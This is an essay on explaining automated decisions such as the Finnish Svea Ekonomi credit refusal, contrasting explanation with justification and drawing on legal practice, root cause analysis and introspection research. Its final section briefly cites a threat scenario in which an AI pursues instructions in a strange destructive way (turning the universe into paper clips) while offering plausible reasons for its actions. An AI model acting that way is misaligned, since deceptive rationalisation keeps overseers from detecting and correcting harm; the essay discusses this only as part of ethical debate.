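# Explaining Machine Decisions as a Matter of Course and Using the Explanations to Correct the System

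## What it means to explain, justify and correct a machine's decision

Banks, insurers, hospitals and public offices use computer programs to make decisions about people, or to advise the employees who make them. An explanation of such a decision is an understandable account of how particular inputs led to the outcome. People mostly ask one another for explanations after a decision has hurt someone, often when they are considering a lawsuit. Some argue that machines should explain their decisions as a matter of course, because an operator can rerun a machine's decision exactly and because the explanation may show where the system went wrong. This proposal involves several separate operations, from keeping a record to repairing a program, which people tend to confuse in everyday speech.

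A loan refusal in Finland illustrates most of the distinctions. In July 2015 a man in his thirties tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the finance company Svea Ekonomi turned him down. He asked the company to justify its decision. According to *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, an account by the non-profit research group AlgorithmWatch, the company first replied that no justification was required, and then that it had relied on a rating from a credit scoring service. The man had no payment defaults on file, and nobody had looked into his income. The service had scored him on his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue. It gave men fewer points than women because men default more often, and it gave Finnish speakers fewer points than Swedish speakers. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

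The applicant wants to know why the company turned him down and whether he can do anything about it. An engineer working for the lender would ask whether the system worked as intended and, if not, which part failed and how many other applicants it affected. A court needs to know whether a legally forbidden ground influenced the outcome. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, argues that no single explanation can serve developers, auditors and clients, and the Finnish case fits that view. The applicant could do nothing with the fact that a woman would have got the loan, but the tribunal that later heard the case singled it out as remarkable.

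### Why the makers cannot simply read off the reasons

A trained model is a program that learns its rule from examples. A programmer writes a learning procedure, which goes through records of past cases and adjusts a set of numbers, the model's parameters, until the outputs fit the known outcomes. The inputs are data about a new case, such as an applicant's age, and the output might be a score. The score alone does not determine whether an applicant is refused, because a company also sets the pass mark, chooses the data sources and decides whether an employee looks at the result. A decision system is the trained model together with the data, rules and people that turn its output into a decision. For example, Svea Ekonomi's failure to ask about income was a failure of the decision system rather than of the score.

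The Finnish score was simple enough that anyone with its table of points could have worked out the result by hand. The points followed from the share of people with poor credit records in each group. Many other systems use neural networks, which pass the inputs through layers of arithmetic and produce long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. A network's makers can print out every activation, but none is labelled with a meaning such as "income too low", and a single output may depend on a great many of them.

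Researchers disagree about how much of this they will be able to understand. For years, the AI company Anthropic's interpretability team aimed mainly to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has moved towards monitoring models and tracing the causes of particular unwanted behaviours. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is more hopeful about the original aim, and proposes as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most of the individual computing units (neurons) in models with up to trillions of parameters. Even if that is right, someone who knew what each neuron responds to would still have to trace how the network turned one applicant's data into a refusal.

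### Explanation, justification and disclosure

A justification is an argument that a decision was right by some standard, whether or not it describes how the decision came about. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) also distinguishes justifying a decision from explaining how it was made. Górski compares the machine with a judge. Bias, intuition or mood may influence a judge's verdict, but the written judgment sets out the facts, the law and an argument connecting them. Nobody expects it to record what happened in the judge's brain. Philosophers of science similarly distinguish the context of discovery, how someone arrived at a result, from the context of justification, how that person defends it.

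In the Finnish case, the explanation is that the applicant scored too low because of his gender, language, age and address. The company justified the practice on economic grounds, according to a statement by Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, Kirsi Pimiä, on the website of Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. The tribunal could accept the explanation in full and still reject the justification, and it found the practice unlawful under anti-discrimination law.

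Under American credit rules, a lender can explain a decision without justifying it. A lender that refuses credit based on a score must disclose the factors that actually counted, and the official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9* from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), gives "age of automobile" as an example. The lender must name that factor even if the applicant cannot see what the age of a car has to do with repaying a debt. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) calls a model nonintuitive when, as in this case, its rules are clear enough but rest on statistical relationships that people cannot make sense of. It calls a model inscrutable when its rules defy understanding even on direct inspection. A plain description of the rules deals with inscrutability, but it does not settle whether a rule about cars is a defensible basis for lending.

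Writers use "explanation" and "justification" in different ways. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats an explanation as one part of a justification, which must therefore include what led to the decision as well as why it was right and just. Górski would let a lender keep the model's inner workings closed, so long as the applicant receives the facts, the relevant law and a chain of argument. That may be more useful to the applicant, but it could mislead an engineer trying to repair the system. A refusal can be defensible on grounds that had no part in producing it, and an engineer who took those grounds for the cause would look for the fault in the wrong place. An explanation is faithful when it matches what drove the system's decision.

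Publishing a program's code is different from explaining its decisions. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) points out that a trained model's source code shows the learning method but not the rule that the method drew from the data. The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar view in a case summarised in its *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated assessment. The court held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the assessment and how, and that merely handing over an algorithm is not enough.

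*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) argues that a company can explain its decisions without revealing its trade secrets. In its example, an investigator who suspects that race affected a loan decision can run the same application again with only the race changed and compare the two results.

A global explanation describes the system as a whole, while a local explanation accounts for one decision. Górski gives the example of a model that puts half its weight on income across all applicants but refuses one applicant because of credit history. Someone who knew only the overall weights would get the reason for that refusal wrong. Conversely, Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that some subtle kinds of discrimination appear only in aggregate, so someone could read one sound-looking local explanation after another and miss them.

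### Three questions about one decision

Doshi-Velez and colleagues ask of an explanation that it let an observer judge how far a particular input influenced or settled the output. To do that it should answer at least one of three questions:

- Which factors mattered most in the decision?
- Would the decision have been different if a certain factor had been different?
- Why did two cases that look alike come out differently, or two unlike cases the same?

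An example with invented numbers shows how the answers can differ. Suppose the pass mark is 50 points and the applicant scores 46, having lost six points for being a man, five for speaking Finnish and two for living in the countryside. An attribution, which is an explanation that gives each input a share of the credit or blame for the output, would list those three losses in order of size. A counterfactual explanation states which change to the inputs would have changed the decision. Without the gender penalty he would score 52 and pass, and without the language penalty he would score 51 and also pass, but moving to town would bring him only to 48. His address therefore lowered his score but did not change the outcome. Removing either of the other two penalties would have changed it, so calling either gender or language "the reason" for the refusal would mislead. In a comparison of two similar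 cases, a Swedish-speaking neighbour who matched him in everything else would have got the loan, and language would account for the whole difference between them.

With a table of points, all three answers come from simple addition. In a neural network, the effect of one input can depend on the others, and answering takes much more computation.

Legal sources differ on what a lender should explain. Under the American commentary, a lender need only name the factors: a notice may read "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's residence was too short. The Court of Justice suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result, which answers the counterfactual question. Comparing similar cases tests consistency. In an example from Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a bank may properly base a loan decision on income but still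 go wrong by giving income different weight for applicants whose cases look alike.

### Errors and faults

An error is a single wrong decision, and a fault is a cause in the data, the model or the rules that produces errors, usually more than one. Svea Ekonomi's refusal in 2015 was an error under Finland's Non-Discrimination Act, though not by the company's own criteria, since the system did what the company intended. The fault was a scoring rule that took points from every man and every Finnish speaker who applied. Pimiä said that, as far as her office knew, other creditors used similar scoring without assessing anyone's individual solvency.

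A system can make errors even when nothing in it is faulty. A lender might refuse everyone with a 30 per cent chance of default. If its estimates are exactly right, seven of every ten people it refuses would, on average, have repaid. Each of the seven has reason to complain, but an engineer would find nothing to repair and could only look for better information or propose a different cut-off.

An explanation of an error may also fail to identify the underlying fault. A rerun showing that race changed the outcome of an application can be enough for a court. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that the company may then look for the next level of cause, such as bad training data or a bad algorithm. The engineer has to find that cause because bad data and a bad algorithm need different remedies.

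Correcting a decision means reversing it for the person concerned, while correcting the system means removing the fault so that it doesn't affect later applicants. A lender might approve an applicant who complains but leave its scoring method unchanged, or change the method but let earlier refusals stand. The Finnish tribunal's order addressed the system by prohibiting the practice and setting a conditional fine of €100,000 to enforce the ban. In a separate complaint against the same company, over an upper age limit for credit, a regulator addressed both the system and the individual. *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019), a notice on the European Data Protection Board's website, reports that the company had to change how it assessed creditworthiness and inform the complainant about the logic of the automated decision, which is a separate step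 from reversing it.

### What could become routine

"Explain as a matter of course" can mean keeping a record of each decision, producing an explanation of it, or having somebody read that explanation. An organisation can do one of these routinely and the others rarely or never.

The first step is to keep a record. People usually remember at least some of their reasons for a decision, but a computer system stores only what its designers program it to store, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues stress. A company therefore has to decide what to record before the system makes its first decision, not after the first complaint. A lender might then store a record of every case but wait to explain a decision until someone objects to it.

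An organisation gives a routine explanation for every decision of a given type. It gives an on-demand explanation only when someone asks, usually after harm has occurred. American lenders that refuse credit may use either approach, by sending the specific reasons with the refusal or by telling the applicant of the right to request them. Successful applicants receive no reasons under either approach, although granting a loan that the borrower cannot repay is also an error.

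Reading the explanations is the step that takes human time. A bank could generate a million explanations a year and file them unread. If it sends each one to the applicant, the applicant may read it, but they see only one decision and cannot tell that the same factor appeared in thousands of others. To notice that, someone inside the organisation or an outside inspector has to compare many cases.

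### From record to repair

To get from a decision to a corrected system, an organisation has to carry out six steps:

1. **Record.** The operator stores the inputs, the version of the model, the output, and whatever rules or people did with that output. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, sets a demanding standard for records of contestable decisions. Readers should be able to explain the outcome from the record and the items it cites, see what they may rely on it for, challenge it, and work it out again or learn why they cannot. The record must also be true, which is a separate matter from whether the decision was right.
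2. **Explain.** From the record and the model, someone computes an answer to one or more of the three questions.
3. **Check the explanation.** An explanation can be clear and plausible and still be unfaithful. If it names income as the deciding factor, the checker changes the income, runs the system again and sees whether the decision changes.
4. **Find the fault.** An investigator works back from one error, or from a pattern across many explanations, to a cause in the data, the model or the surrounding rules.
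5. **Repair.** Engineers or managers change whatever was at fault. They may correct the data, train the model afresh, alter the model directly, or rewrite a rule such as the one that let Svea Ekonomi ignore income.
6. **Test again.** The operator runs stored cases through the repaired system, to see whether the old errors have gone and whether new ones have appeared. Deleting an input may not be enough, because a model can often reconstruct it from others: shopping records, for instance, can reveal a customer's age and gender. The stored cases also help the operator to identify the people whom the old system wrongly refused.

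## Why human decisions are mostly explained on demand and after harm

Svea Ekonomi gave the Finnish applicant no reasons until he asked. People also explain most of their decisions only when asked. Explaining takes time that the decision-maker could spend on something else, so others ask for an explanation only when they expect it to be worth that time. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of medicine: if doctors had to talk a colleague through each diagnosis and treatment, they might catch some mistakes, but they would have time for fewer patients. Newly qualified doctors must routinely explain their decisions to senior colleagues, but experienced doctors don't have to, because they are less likely to be wrong and their time is more valuable.

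### When people owe each other an explanation

Doshi-Velez and colleagues draw on American law and social custom to identify three conditions under which people consider someone obliged to explain a decision. The first is that the decision affected somebody else. An investor who loses her own money doesn't have to explain her strategy to anyone, but a client whose money she loses may well be entitled to an explanation.

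Knowing whether the decision was wrong must also be useful. In law, this knowledge is mostly used to assign blame and compensate the injured person, although an explanation can also improve later decisions. A casino has no use for the reasoning behind a winning bet at roulette, since it cannot get the money back and the same situation will not come up again.

Finally, there must be some reason to suspect an error. The inputs may look wrong, as when a surgeon postpones an operation because of the phase of the moon, or a lender refuses a loan without checking the applicant's credit report. The outcome may look wrong, as when two apparently identical applicants get different answers. Sometimes the decision-maker's position is enough. Company directors can enrich themselves at their shareholders' expense, so people may want them to explain their decisions publicly and in advance, even if nothing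 seems wrong.

These conditions are matters of degree. People may demand an explanation on weak evidence of error if the injury is serious and easy to put right, or for a minor harm if the evidence is strong.

Explaining decisions only when someone suspects a problem saves a great deal of effort, but nobody looks into errors that seem normal. The Finnish applicant had no payment defaults, so the refusal surprised him. A man with a few missed payments would probably have blamed those, and might never have learned that he had also lost points for being a man.

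### How a lawsuit extracts an explanation

In an American civil case, the three conditions are procedural requirements. To bring a case, the complainant must show an injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy, which covers the first two. The third is the burden of production, which requires the complainant to put forward some evidence of a mistake or wrongdoing before the defendant has to answer. The defendant must then either offer an innocent explanation or concede the error.

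In most discrimination cases, the complainant needs some evidence of intentional bias before the defendant has to explain the decision, even though only the defendant may know the reasons for it. In jury selection, employment and housing, however, statistics can be enough. If an employer's decisions disproportionately exclude one race or gender, the employer may have to explain them, even if nobody has shown what any manager was thinking. Doshi-Velez and colleagues attribute this exception partly to how severe and common such discrimination is.

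Under strict liability, the defendant's explanation makes no difference. An American injured by a badly designed product can recover damages without any inquiry into how the manufacturer arrived at the design. The rule is meant to make manufacturers inspect and test their products, since they have the expertise and consumers do not. It gives them a financial reason to find faults early, but they need not explain those faults to anyone.

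Whenever a public agency adopts a new policy, it must give the public its reasons. When it later applies the policy to one person, a court will presume that the agency decided correctly, and the agency need only show that its decision was not arbitrary or random. Some national security decisions require no explanation.

A judge can rule on a request for a hearing with little explanation, but must give reasons for a criminal sentence so that the defendant can detect and challenge errors. Jurors, whose decisions may matter just as much, never have to say why they believed one witness and not another. Arguments for this exemption are that public accountability might push jurors towards popular but legally incorrect verdicts, and that challenges to their reasoning would weaken confidence in trials and clog the courts. *The Case Against Explainability* suggests that deliberation, rather than published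 reasons, restrains jurors' judgment.

The decisions people are expected to explain also change over time. Until 1969, an American who wanted a divorce had to prove that a spouse had done something wrong, such as adultery. California then dropped the requirement, and every other state eventually followed. Doshi-Velez and colleagues conclude that the present rules reflect the nature of the decision, social norms, costs and some historical accident.

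Most of the routine explanations in these examples come before any harm, or at least before anyone complains. Informed consent likewise requires a doctor to explain a procedure before the patient agrees to it. *The Case Against Explainability* argues that having to give reasons makes people decide more slowly and carefully, and that the possibility of having to give them may have some of this effect. If so, on-demand explanation also influences many decisions that nobody questions. Doshi-Velez and colleagues, however, cite research in which the need to explain had both positive and negative effects on people's choices.

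### What liability does to the explanation

An explanation given in a lawsuit may come months or years after the decision, because the complainant first has to suffer a harm, suspect an error and gather evidence. Many medical providers require doctors to write notes on each visit, but most decision-makers keep no such record. The law generally assumes that they can remember their reasons and give them if asked.

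The person explaining a decision after it has caused harm also has something to lose. A defendant who admits a mistake may be held liable for it, so even an honest one will tend to stress whatever makes the decision look reasonable. The result may be closer to a justification than an explanation. It can still be accurate, and the other side's lawyers will look for weaknesses in it, but they too are trying to win the case.

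Liability also affects how far an investigation goes. Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug because two drugs come in almost identical boxes. If the nurse's carelessness is enough to make the hospital liable, the court can decide the case without asking about the boxes. An out-of-court settlement may end the investigation even sooner. The lawsuit compensates the patient, which is important, but the next nurse will face the same boxes.

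### Investigations that set blame aside

Some industries separate the search for causes from the question of who should pay. Under the international rules for civil aviation, the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's official accident reports out of civil suits for damages. The reasoning is that pilots and mechanics will be more candid if their answers can't be used to make them pay. Flying has become much safer over the decades investigators have worked this way, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved, so the trend alone cannot show how much the investigations contributed.

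Hospitals have a similar practice called root cause analysis. According to *Training health care professionals in root cause analysis*, the method began in engineering, spread to industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and reached health care in the 1990s. A small team interviews the people involved, reads the documents and tries to establish what happened, how and why. A common technique is to ask "why?" of each answer in turn, which in the example above would lead from the nurse to the boxes. *Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system and root cause analysis*, a study of a Scottish teaching hospital, describes the method's assumption that errors usually have several causes and reflect a failure of the system rather than of one person. It defines a root cause as the element that, if corrected, would prevent similar incidents, which is close to what an engineer means by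 a fault.

The term "root cause analysis" can mislead. *Root Cause Analysis*, a primer from AHRQ, the US government's health research agency, explains that several errors and weaknesses often have to coincide before a patient comes to harm. An investigator who calls one of them "the cause" may overlook how they combined, so some specialists prefer the term "systems analysis".

Explaining an event takes time and effort even when blame is set aside. *Experience feedback committees* (François, Lecoanet and colleagues, 2018) studied a year's work by the 20 committees that carried out such analyses in the medical departments of a large French hospital. The committees reviewed 1,707 adverse events (incidents that harmed patients or could have) and decided on 206 corrective actions. They still had to choose which events to explain, and made full analyses of only 91, about one in nineteen.

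The evidence that these investigations prevent errors is weak. Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017) note in *Our current approach to root cause analysis* that the rate of adverse events in health care had hardly changed after more than a decade of efforts to reduce it. The investigations may still have helped, since the rate might otherwise have risen. Kellogg and colleagues also examined the solutions that investigators had proposed over eight years. Most were weak actions that were unlikely to prevent future mistakes, according to the summary in *Hospital managers’ experiences of conducting a root cause analysis*. Safety specialists generally count retraining and reminders as weak because they depend on people remembering to behave differently. They prefer changes to equipment, such as new boxes for the drugs.

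A Spanish-led review of 21 studies came to a similar view. It concluded that root cause analysis is useful for identifying causes but "not for implementing effective measures to prevent their recurrence", according to a passage quoted in TapRooT's *Why Does Healthcare Root Cause Analysis Fail?*. TapRooT sells its own method of root cause analysis, so it has an interest in showing that other methods fail, but the conclusion comes from the review. In *Does root cause analysis improve patient safety?*, Shah, Falconer and Cimiotti (2022) reviewed ten studies from US hospitals for military veterans. All ten looked back at changes that hospitals had already made, which makes it hard to separate the effects of those changes from the effects of other events at the time.

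If these findings are right, hospitals have more trouble fixing problems than explaining them. An investigator can correctly identify the boxes as the cause and still recommend only that nurses read the labels more carefully.

### How well people know their own reasons

Courts and accident investigators depend on people to say why they acted as they did. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often cannot do this accurately. In one experiment, presented to passers-by as a consumer survey, 52 people judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, almost everybody denied it.

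In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later answered questions such as which detergent came to mind. The word pairs raised the frequency of related answers, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never gave the pairs as the reason for an answer. They said, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

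People also named causes that had no effect. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the corridor outside. Their ratings of the film were no lower than those of students who watched in quiet, but 55 per cent of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a decision by judging which causes would plausibly lead to it, not by remembering how they reached it. Their explanations are right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. On this account, a loan officer who marked down an applicant because of the applicant's accent might sincerely cite income as the reason.

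The experiments have limits, several of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. The researchers had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong about their reasons. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The experiments also did not rule out that people could report their reasons accurately under some conditions, such as when someone coached them or interrupted them in the middle of a decision.

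A philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that critics of introspection have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself. Suppose that shoppers looked at the stockings from left to right and kept switching to the next pair as long as it seemed no worse than the last. They would end up with the right-most pair, and "it seemed the best quality" would be an honest account of their thinking. This defence of introspection is fair, but it would not help an investigator much. To prevent the error, the investigator needs to know that the position of the stockings affected the choice, whether or not the shopper was aware of it.

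#### Explaining choices that people never made

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to catch individual people giving reasons that could not be true. The researchers showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 such trials, or 13 per cent. Counting every later form of detection, they noticed it in no more than 26 per cent.

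Most participants easily gave reasons for the false choice. Independent raters found these reasons as confident, detailed and emotional as the reasons for real choices. Some participants mentioned a feature that only the swapped face had, which could not have influenced their choice. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) reports similar results with shoppers whose jam and tea samples were switched. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps, and they missed at least half even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

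Later experiments also found low rates of immediate detection, but many more people turn out to have noticed when the experimenter asks afterwards. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, participants reported 18.9 per cent of 238 manipulations at once and 60.9 per cent at some point. In a Singapore replication, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, participants reported 16.9 per cent of swaps at once, but three-quarters of the 32 had mentioned a swap by the time they finished answering a general question about problems with the task.

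*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe et al., 2025) tested whether people notice the swap and keep quiet. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, and the program swapped eight of their choices. Participants reported 56 per cent of the swaps at once, but could pick out 84 per cent when asked afterwards. Their pupils widened, a sign of surprise, even in trials where they had said nothing. In a second experiment with black-and-white faces, 23 people could pick out only 43 per cent of the swaps afterwards, so poor memory for unfamiliar faces may account for part of the original result. People may also have different reasons for keeping quiet when an experimenter performs a card trick in person.

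These results are better evidence that people know what they chose than that they explain it truthfully. Of the ten people in the first experiment who never objected to a swap, nine said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for choosing them. They knew what they had chosen, but gave a false explanation because the situation seemed to call for one. An employee who has to explain a manager's decision may be under similar pressure, with more at stake.

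#### When people get their reasons right

The strongest evidence in favour of human explanations comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), which reports five studies with 1,144 people in total. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes or pairs of films. The options differed in nine respects, such as size and kitchen quality for the homes, and participants then said how much weight they had given to each. The researchers estimated the real weights by fitting statistical models to the choices, and compared them with the weights participants had reported.

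For homes, the correlation between stated and estimated weights averaged 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, where 1 would be a perfect match. For films it was 0.57. Decision scientists who read a description of the homes task expected only 0.44. Other people, who saw all of a participant's choices and earned more money for accurate answers, named the weights less accurately than the participant did. This suggests that participants had some direct knowledge of their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson had proposed that people guess their reasons from their behaviour. Participants were worse at describing how they had combined the weights into a choice. Between 35 and 47 per cent described the whole method correctly, against 17 per cent by chance.

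The conditions favoured accurate answers. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, questioned them right after the last choice, and gave them no reason to distort their answers. A defendant in a lawsuit usually has none of these advantages.

Accuracy also varied from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who considered themselves insightful were no more accurate than others. In the experiment with faces, people sounded as confident when they gave false reasons as when they gave true ones, so a listener cannot rely on a speaker's confidence. Morris and colleagues could tell whose explanations were right because they could compare each one with a hundred of that person's choices. A court usually has one decision to examine and cannot ask the person to make it again with a single fact changed.

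## The case for explaining every machine decision, and the objections

With a machine, an operator can change a single fact and run the decision again. The case for explaining machine decisions as a matter of course starts from that possibility and has four premises:

1. An operator who has kept the inputs and the exact version of the model can replay a decision as often as necessary, with any input changed.
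2. A program has no job or reputation to protect, so embarrassment and fear of liability do not distort an account of how it reached a result.
3. A faulty model goes on making the same kind of error in the same kind of case until somebody changes it.
4. An explanation of one such error can reveal the fault behind it.

If all four hold, someone who reads explanations from the start can find a fault after a few errors, and the operator can fix it before it affects many more people.

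Doshi-Velez and colleagues say that machines have two advantages over people in explaining decisions, reproducibility and freedom from social pressure. They see no need to exempt programs from giving reasons in the way that the law exempts jurors.

Both advantages have limits. A replay covers the model but not the employee who overrode its output, and it is impossible if the company kept no record. Although the program has no interests to protect, the company that runs it does, and the company chooses how to explain decisions and who sees the explanations. *The Case Against Explainability* points out that a lender and an applicant are often adversaries, because the applicant wants an explanation to help change the outcome. It also notes that people have found several ways to manipulate explanations.

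The case for routine explanation depends most on the fact that machines repeat their faults. A lender's model handles the same situations every day and may process every applicant, while a biased loan officer repeats errors only with the applicants that officer sees. Supporters therefore drop one of the usual conditions for demanding an explanation, that somebody already has reason to suspect an error.

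### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a single fault makes 1 per cent of a lender's decisions wrong, applicants contest 2 per cent of those wrong decisions, and an explanation of a wrong decision reveals the fault half the time.

If the lender explains decisions only on demand, it makes 100 errors in its first 10,000 decisions. Applicants contest two of those errors, and on average one of the two explanations reveals the fault. If somebody reads every explanation, they see two errors in the first 200 decisions, and again, one of the two explanations reveals the fault on average. If somebody reads a random tenth of the explanations, the lender makes about 2,000 decisions and 20 errors before they have seen two of the errors explained.

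| Practice | Decisions before discovery | Errors before discovery | Explanations read |
|---|---|---|---|
| On demand | 10,000 | 100 | 2 to 200 |
| Random tenth | 2,000 | 20 | 200 |
| Every decision | 200 | 2 | 200 |

The average number of errors before discovery is 1/(s × r), where s is the share of wrong decisions whose explanations somebody reads and r is the chance that such an explanation reveals the fault. This average does not depend on how common the fault is. A fault that affects one decision in 10,000 takes a hundred times as long to find as one that affects one in 100, but on average it harms the same number of people before it is found. Luck also matters, and even a lender that reads every explanation has about a one in twenty chance of needing more than 600 decisions to find the fault.

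On-demand explanation reduces the lender's reading only to the extent that people contest wrong decisions more often than correct ones. If only people with wrong decisions complain, the lender reads two explanations before it finds the fault. If people contest correct decisions as often as wrong ones, it reads 200, as many as under the other two practices, and it still makes 100 errors first.

Whether the lender reads every explanation or a tenth of them, it reads about 200 before finding the fault, which takes about 33 hours at ten minutes each. But the lender does not know in advance whether there is a fault, so it cannot stop at 200. Over 10,000 decisions, reading every explanation takes nearly 1,700 hours, roughly one employee's working year, and reading a tenth takes about 170. A lender could reasonably read every explanation when it introduces or changes a model, since new faults are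 most likely then, and a sample at other times.

The illustration leaves out delay, so it makes on-demand explanation look better than it is. If the lender makes 1,000 decisions a month and an explanation arrives six months after a complaint, the fault causes another 60 errors in the meantime.

#### False alarms and unfaithful explanations

A reader may also see a fault where there is none. Suppose this happens with 5 per cent of the explanations of correct decisions. A reader of 200 explanations will then raise about ten false alarms for each real discovery, and engineers have to investigate them all. If they have time for only one alarm in five and cannot tell which are real, the chance that an explanation leads to the fault falls from one half to one tenth. The lender would then need 1,000 decisions and ten errors to find it. Ten errors is still far fewer than 100, but the engineers would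 spend most of their time on problems that don't exist.

Unfaithful explanations have a similar effect if they occur at random. Suppose only two in five explanations are faithful and the others never reveal the fault. The chance that an explanation reveals the fault then drops from 50 to 20 per cent. Finding the fault now takes 500 decisions and five errors if every explanation is read, and 25,000 decisions and 250 errors if explanations are given only on demand. These figures are all two and a half times as high as before, so routine explanation keeps its fifty-fold advantage.

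However, explanations may not be unfaithful at random. The method that produces them may repeat its errors, just as the program does. "Half the time" could then mean that half of all faults show up in every explanation and the other half in none. Someone who read every explanation would discover a visible fault at the first error, after 100 decisions on average, but would never discover an invisible one. Worse, the lender might take thousands of harmless-looking explanations as evidence that nothing was wrong.

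### Cost and lost accuracy

Doshi-Velez and colleagues considered requiring machines to explain every decision and advised against it. Building a system that can explain its decisions takes extra engineering and computing, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. As an example of a pointless requirement, they describe making a toaster explain why it decided the bread was ready. The manufacturer might respond by leaving out the smart toasting feature.

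The designers also have to decide in advance which terms the explanations will use. A doctor can answer an unexpected question about age afterwards, but if the company never recorded patients' ages, nobody can find out whether a model has been inferring them from other data. The company therefore has to collect sensitive information to show that it isn't misusing that information.

A requirement to explain could also lead a company to choose a worse model. Its software might reject any solution that cannot be reduced to factors people understand, or a manager might prefer a less accurate model because its reasons are easier to defend in court. In the illustration, reading every explanation rather than waiting for complaints spared 98 applicants a wrong decision. If the lender had to use a model that made one more wrong decision in every hundred, the 100 extra errors over the same 10,000 decisions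 would cancel that gain.

The lender can avoid losing accuracy by keeping its model and computing explanations with separate software, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest. Those explanations then need checking because they don't come from the model itself. The group also thinks some loss of accuracy can be worthwhile, for instance if it allows a lender to verify that its loan decisions do not discriminate.

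In 2017 the group recommended that, for the time being, a machine should be able to explain its decision wherever the law would require a person to do so. Companies could then not escape scrutiny by handing decisions to software, and they would not have to pay for explanations that nobody is entitled to. The group acknowledged that it had little data on the actual costs and wanted the question revisited from time to time.

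This is a sensible minimum, but like the human practice, it leaves errors that look normal unexamined. The human standard also developed for people whose decisions nobody can rerun. The group's proposal does at least require companies to store data on each decision from the start, which both kinds of explanation require.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues also describe a compromise in which regulators require explanations for only a proportion of decisions, or only in certain contexts. A system could then use more complicated reasoning in the few cases that need it. Regulators would have to watch which cases a company leaves unexplained, because unusual cases are also where a model has learned from the fewest examples.

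The philosopher Scott Robbins objects to any general requirement that AI be explainable. He argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, not on whether a machine made it. For example, nobody needs an explanation from a program that sorts holiday photographs. Even when a decision does need an explanation, he thinks the explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable, and anyone who knows that could program those considerations directly instead of having a model learn them.

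Robbins is right that how much explanation a decision deserves should depend on the decision. This is consistent with the illustration, since reading 200 explanations to prevent 98 wrongly sorted photographs would be a waste. The catch is less convincing, because people can often recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones. A lender may know that gender must not count against an applicant but not know how best to weigh income, savings and past debts.

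### Whether machines face a double standard

Some philosophers object that people demand more of machines than of each other. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect this is because people overestimate how transparent human decisions are. They review evidence that people often cannot say what drove their choices, and argue that machines are not much worse in some respects and better in others.

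Some writers conclude that an explanation of a machine's decision should resemble the explanations people give of their own decisions, which refer to beliefs, goals and reasons rather than events in the brain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this approach the intentional stance. An observer treats a system as if it had beliefs and aims, and uses them to predict what it will do. A lender could tell an applicant that the system judged his income too low for the loan, without describing its calculations.

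Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the argument to two claims: opaque machines are at least as transparent as people, and if so, nobody has grounds to ask machines for more transparency. Hill disputes only the second, arguing that people tolerate one another's hidden mental processes because those processes are much alike from person to person, change slowly and are reasonably safe. AI systems differ widely from each other, change fast and may reach decisions in ways that no person would.

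His extreme example comes from writers who regard AI as a threat to human survival. They fear that a machine might find some strange way to fulfil its instructions, such as turning the universe into paper clips, which no human decision-maker would choose to do. Even a machine as transparent as a person would not be reassuring, because it could give plausible reasons for its actions.

In response to worries about biased machines, Zerilli and colleagues argue that people are biased too, and that mandatory software upgrades could do for machines what continuing education does for professionals. Hill answers that machines may discriminate in new ways that nobody has learned to look for, and that their discrimination may also be harder to detect than people's.

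Hill shows that two decision-makers can be equally transparent but not equally safe. This justifies asking for more evidence about machines, but that evidence need not be an explanation, and plausible reasons of the sort he describes would make matters worse. His argument also applies more strongly to a large neural network than to a table of points that anyone can inspect, like the one behind the Finnish refusal.

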